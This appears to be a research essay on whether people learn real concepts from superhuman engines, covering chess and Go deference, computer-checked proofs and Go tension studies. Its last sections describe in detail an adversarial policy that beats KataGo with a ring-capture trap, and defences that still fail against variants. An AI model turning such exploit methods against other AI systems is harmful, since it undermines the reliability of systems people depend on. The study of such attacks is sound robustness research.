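Deference can also continue when the AI is no longer available. Suppose Dev gives up an opening because the engine rates it poorly. A year later he still avoids it in tournaments, where he has no computer, and his results improve. He has memorized the engine's verdict, as Marta memorized a move, but still has no reason of his own for it.

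A verdict on an opening, or a rule such as "keep the bishop when the centre is closed", affects every game in which it comes up, including positions the player has never seen, unlike Marta's move. A player who follows such rules can do better on new positions with the engine off, and so pass the most basic test for a concept. Go professionals followed verdicts like this before engines, for example when they dropped a popular move because Go Seigen had criticised it.

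Go players could improve a lot by memorizing an engine's judgments of a few moves. Choi and colleagues found a gain of 0.756 points of win rate per move in Go openings, which adds up to about 11 points over the 15 opening moves a player makes in each game. A player who learned from an engine to avoid three popular moves that each lower his win rate by four points would gain 12 points, whether or not he understood why the moves are bad.

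Knowing why an engine rates an opening poorly helps when circumstances change. The low rating may depend on a reply that works only if the opponent finds ten difficult moves in a row. Few human opponents will find them, so the opening may still be a good choice, particularly in a fast game. Clara can take this into account because she knows the reason for the rating. Dev doesn't, so he can't judge when the opening is still worth playing or whether a slightly different version has the same fault. If a newer engine reverses the rating, he won't know until someone tells him.

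Look-alike cases should therefore show fairly easily whether Dev is remembering a verdict, and so should asking him which detail the verdict depends on. Asking for his reasons is less reliable, because he may have forgotten where the verdict came from and sincerely believe it is his own judgement.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, people can have very good grounds for accepting an AI's result that they don't understand. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that provides a formal language for writing a theorem and every step of its proof. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. An AI may have found the steps by an unreliable method, but the kernel will reject the proof if any step is invalid.

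Dev trusts a move because the engine is usually right, so he has to accept some risk that this move is one of its mistakes. A mathematician who accepts a checked proof relies on the kernel, and the AI's record hardly matters. The kernel might contain an error, but it is small enough for experts to inspect closely. A more practical worry is that the formal theorem may not mean what people think. For example, if someone has written a definition so strictly that no object satisfies it, every statement about all such objects is trivially true. A mathematician has to read the definitions and the statement to rule this out, but doesn't need to follow the proof.

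Mathematicians discussed the difference between trusting a proof and understanding it long before AI could write one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof had far more cases than anyone would want to check by hand. William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over it reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that a proof assistant had checked a full formal proof of the theorem, which gave more reason to believe it but didn't make it much easier to understand.

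Checking a proof can help people understand it when they do the work themselves. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his own proofs, which he wasn't sure of. Volunteers rewrote it for Lean, a proof-checking program, and within about six months had confirmed the part that worried him most. Scholze said the process had also shown him what made the argument work. The volunteers had to break the proof into small steps and ask him about the unclear ones. If an AI writes both the proof and its formal version, nobody needs to discuss the unclear steps.

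The grounds for trusting the AI-written proofs that OpenAI released in 2026 therefore differ from proof to proof. If a proof assistant has checked a proof and mathematicians have confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, they can use the theorem in their own work. Otherwise, someone has to read the argument or rely on the model's track record, as Dev relies on his engine's.

A mathematician can apply a checked theorem correctly to hundreds of new problems without having learned the idea behind its proof. Dev can benefit from a remembered verdict in much the same way, though the mathematician has far better grounds for relying on the theorem. To find out whether the mathematician has learned the idea, a colleague could drop one of the theorem's assumptions and ask whether the conclusion still holds, or ask for a proof of a similar theorem by the same method. The checked proof establishes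 only the original theorem, so it doesn't provide either answer.

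## What does each kind of learning say about the AI's superiority?

Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge people lack. They set computing power aside and call the other two "superhuman knowledge". This grouping is convenient for a study of teaching, but it merges the modest claim that a machine rearranged ideas grandmasters already have with the bold claim that it found an idea they had never had.

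Computing power alone can make an AI superhuman. Schut and colleagues attribute the superhuman strength of early chess engines to the enormous number of variations they could check. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) adds that the limited chess knowledge of the people who wrote early Stockfish's evaluation rules eventually held the engine back. Such a program can beat any grandmaster even if it contains no chess ideas that would surprise them.

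AlphaZero is less likely to be a program of this kind. Silver and colleagues reported that it beat Stockfish while examining only about 80,000 positions a second, a tiny fraction of Stockfish's number, so it must have judged positions better or chosen better ones to examine. But it could judge positions better than Stockfish's handwritten rules did without judging them better than a grandmaster. AlphaZero's knowledge also came from computing power, because training pushed the network towards what earlier searches had found. "Search" below therefore means only the looking ahead that an engine does during a game.

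### Better moves, a better record or a better idea

Marta's gain suggests that the engine's moves in the positions she memorised were better than hers, and a fast search could have found them all. She should still check that the moves are better, since an unfamiliar move can win by surprising people. If her advantage disappears once her opponents have studied the retreat, most of it came from surprise.

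Dev's gain shows that the engine is more reliable than he is in the kinds of position where he has compared the two. He would have gained as much from a program that secretly sent his positions to a stronger grandmaster and passed on her replies, so we can't infer from his results how the engine finds its moves.

Clara improves on new positions with the engine off, so part of the engine's advantage over her must come from an idea that a person can learn and that she had not been using before. That part may be small. If one idea raised a top grandmaster's rating by 20 points, it would close about 3% of the roughly 700-point gap to Stockfish 16, and search could still explain most of the rest.

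Clara's gain also doesn't show that the idea exists inside the engine. An engine that counts only material and looks 20 moves ahead might keep retreating its knights to avoid exchanges with cramped opponents, because each search happens to find that an exchange would leave it with less material later. Clara could learn a general principle from those games even though nobody could find it in the program. Schut and colleagues have separate evidence on this point, because they extracted their concepts from AlphaZero's network.

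### How much should a gain on new cases change our minds?

Suppose we are choosing between two explanations of an engine's strength. Under "search only", it finds better moves case by case, and its play contains no useful principle that strong players aren't already using. Under "learnable new ideas", its play contains at least one such principle, and strong players could learn it. If *P* is the probability we gave to learnable new ideas before the experiment, then after a gain on held-out cases it becomes

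*P* × *a* / (*P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*),

where *a* is the chance of seeing a gain if there are learnable new ideas and *b* is the chance of seeing one under search only. All the numbers in this table are invented, and *P* starts at 50%.

| Experiment | *a* | *b* | New ideas, after a gain | New ideas, after no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before and after the lessons | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
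| Same, with a control curriculum | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

In the simple experiment, *b* is high because players can improve through practice or by learning to expect strange moves. A control curriculum removes most of those gains, so any concept-specific gain that remains is much stronger evidence. The grandmaster study resembles the simple experiment because its human participants had no control curriculum. In the reward-network experiment, the machine players did not search ahead, so search could not explain their advantage.

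The result also depends on the starting probability. For an old version of Stockfish, whose evaluation rules came from people, we might start with a 10% probability of learnable new ideas. The same concept-specific gain would then raise that probability to only 53%.

### Was the idea new?

Even a convincing gain does not show what the player learned. A chess player might judge a sacrifice by adding the material balance to the strength of the attack it brings. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice has a material balance of −3. With an invented value of +2 for the attack, the total is −1, so the player does not make the sacrifice. A lesson could change that decision in at least three ways.

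| What the player learns | Value of the sacrifice | Where else the player's choices change |
|---|---|---|
| To care less about material (reweighting) | 0.6 × (−3) + 2 = +0.2 | Wherever material is at stake |
| That a pawn on h6 makes this sacrifice work (recombination) | −3 + 2 + a bonus of 2 = +1 | Only where the same features occur together |
| To see a feature the player had never considered (new concept) | −3 + 2 + the value of the new feature | Even between positions that look identical on every feature the player knew |

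Schut and colleagues' discussion of their results mostly supports reweighting and recombination. They suspect that AlphaZero puts less value on material than human players do and switches sides of the board more readily, which are both differences of weight. They say that players know the elements of the concept behind the queen sacrifice from other contexts, and that the novelty lies in their "combined application". They also suspect that people have fixed expectations about which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero formed its own.

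They admit that any description of a new concept in ordinary language "will inevitably resemble existing concepts", because words already stand for ideas people have. For example, a new concept might look like a familiar sacrifice for long-term compensation. They argue that it could still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces, and that a truly new concept might need a new word.

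That is a fair defence against a critic who rejects a concept merely because its description sounds familiar. But if every description will sound familiar, no description can show that a concept is new. The numerical novelty score doesn't settle whether a concept is new, because a concept could also score well if AlphaZero combined familiar ideas in ways people seldom do.

A researcher could test for a new concept directly by giving players pairs of positions that match on every feature strong players are known to use but need different moves. A player who had only changed the weights they gave those features, or learned a new combination of them, would treat both positions alike. Listing the features is difficult because grandmasters rely on patterns they can't describe, so an apparently new feature might be one they had used for years without naming it.

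Recombining familiar concepts can still be valuable. A fork only combines two ordinary attacks, yet a beginner who already understands attacks plays much better after learning to see forks. Most chess concepts probably began as combinations like this. But the grandmasters could already have thought "provoke the pawn, then give up the queen", because they knew all its parts. They just had no reason to consider it in that position. Saying that they learned to consider it from AlphaZero is a much weaker claim than saying that AlphaZero has thoughts nobody could have had.

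The best-known example of machine knowledge, move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, raises the same question. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues treat it as a prominent case of something only machines knew. It was a shoulder hit, a standard way of pressing on an opposing stone from a diagonal point, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever played it that early. They knew the technique but had too narrow a view of where it was good.

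### Professionals who leave more unsettled

Professional Go may offer a case of reweighting on a larger scale. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a position players leave unresolved. They used KataGo to estimate who will end up owning each point, added stones at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. They gave a stronger link to groups and areas that responded to the same stones, especially if they were close together.

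Their measure of tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which rises when many parts of the board depend on one another. In an invented example, two groups joined by a link of 0.2 have a tension of 0.2, while three groups all joined to each other by links of 0.2 have a tension of 0.4.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Since 2016, the tension in professionals' play around the middle of the game has come close to that of the engine Leela Zero. Professionals didn't need a new concept for this, because Go players have long used the word *aji* for the potential that remains in an unsettled position. They may simply have come to value it more.

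Greater tension isn't necessarily a sign of skill, since beginners start fights they can't resolve and their games have more tension than masters' games. Cerioli and colleagues find that modern professionals, unlike beginners, create tension by coordinating stones over the whole board, as engines do. But in balanced positions, human players make more errors as fights accumulate late in the middle game, while the tournament engines in the comparison keep their error rates low. If professionals did get their preference for unsettled positions from AI, they didn't also get the engines' ability to handle them.

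It isn't certain that they took it from AI. The rise began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues point out that Go programs made an important advance around that time, but the programs were still far weaker than professionals. AlphaGo may have accelerated a change already under way.

### What successful teaching cannot reveal

A teaching experiment can find only concepts that people are able to learn. Suppose one engine has five useful concepts that people can learn, and another has the same five plus 5,000 that no human could grasp. A perfect teaching experiment would give the same result for both.

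Before any grandmaster saw a puzzle, Schut and colleagues had looked for only one concept per plan and kept only those that a weaker "student" network could learn. The network test removed nearly all the candidates, but they attribute this to how they chose the student, so it doesn't show that most of AlphaZero's ideas are too hard for people to learn.

Failed teaching is even harder to interpret. Suppose we add a third explanation, that the engine has new ideas people can't learn, and start by giving all three the same probability. An experiment with a control curriculum should produce a gain about as rarely under this explanation as under the search-only explanation. With the numbers from the table, if there is no gain, the probability of learnable new ideas falls from 33% to 21% and the other two rise to about 40% each, so the experiment doesn't help us choose between those two.

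Experts may also fail to learn a concept because it was taught badly. The grandmasters had four puzzles per concept and no explanation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that some models can now justify their moves in English and suggests that this could speed up human learning. If experts improve after a better lesson but not after a worse one, the teaching caused the earlier failure.

If good teachers keep failing to convey the engine's advantage, there may be no short lesson that covers many cases. A researcher could measure this by counting how many new positions a player handles better for each example studied. Twenty examples that help with 200 varied positions contain a principle. But if every additional 20 examples help only with 20 close copies, the engine's advantage may consist of thousands of small adjustments that have little in common.

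AlphaFold may be an example. Biologists use its predictions of protein shapes, but Brinkmann and colleagues observe that these have not yet led to new human intuitions about how proteins fold. They place AlphaFold among discoveries that are hard for people both to make and to pass on, and call it "unlearnable". Their evidence doesn't establish that, because they offer AlphaFold as an illustration and did not try to teach anyone what it has found. Biologists may lack a suitable lesson, or there may be no compact principle to teach.

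### A beginner-level program with something to teach

A machine doesn't have to be stronger than people to teach them a new concept, as an example from Go shows. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained by playing repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo. The program learned only from its own moves in those games, so it became good at exploiting KataGo rather than imitating it.

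The program lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it before KataGo reacts. The program won 97% of its games when KataGo simulated 4,096 continuations per move, a setting far stronger than the best humans, and 72% when KataGo simulated ten million. KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so anyone who deferred to that estimate would have been misled.

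The program plays ordinary Go at a novice level. It ranked about 17 kyu on a public server, and a novice on the research team beat it. KataGo beats professionals, the program beats KataGo, and novices can beat the program. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) cites this as a failure of transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied records of the program's games and then used its strategy without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, then the strongest available on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several more engines in the same way.

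Pelrine clearly learned a concept from the program. Every game he played was a new case, and some of his opponents were engines that the program had never trained against. From the first move of the nine-stone game, the bot's stones surrounded the area where the trap begins, so he had to adapt the plan. Yet any competent player can beat the program he learned from.

Learning a concept from a machine therefore shows only that the machine was ahead of the learner on at least one kind of problem, not that it is stronger overall. This program was ahead of everybody at beating KataGo. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the team knows, nobody had exploited this weakness before. The concept is valuable only against opponents that share the weakness, whereas AlphaZero's plans are supposed to be good against anyone.

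The case also shows that an engine can search far beyond human limits and still lack an idea that amateurs easily learn. More search does help. Raising KataGo's search from 1,600 to 500,000 continuations led it to a winning move in eight of ten decisive positions from games it had lost. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million continuations per move, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

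Engineers then tried to teach the engines the missing idea. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The table shows how often the new attackers won when the defending engine examined 65,536 continuations per move.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's regular training plus positions with rings, version of May 2024 | 56% |
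| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

The engines trained against particular attacks usually defeated them but still lost to variants. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the variants only subtly different and about equally easy to defend against. By the standard this report applies to people, these engines had learned something closer to Marta's memorised retreat than to Clara's principle.

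Pelrine also tried to reproduce the newer attacks by hand. One, which builds a larger ring, worked on the third attempt against a December 2023 version of KataGo searching 4,096 continuations. Another gets KataGo to give away two stones so that a dead group comes back to life. The attacking program won 91% of its games with this attack when KataGo searched 512 continuations, but Pelrine succeeded only when KataGo played almost without search, and failed repeatedly at 256 and 512.

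Pelrine understood the trick well enough to explain what it requires. KataGo's search has to give that part of the board enough attention for it to offer the stones, but not so much that it looks a few moves further and finds the danger. The attacking program can probably control this far more precisely than a person can, so Pelrine learned the idea behind the attack but not the program's skill in carrying it out.
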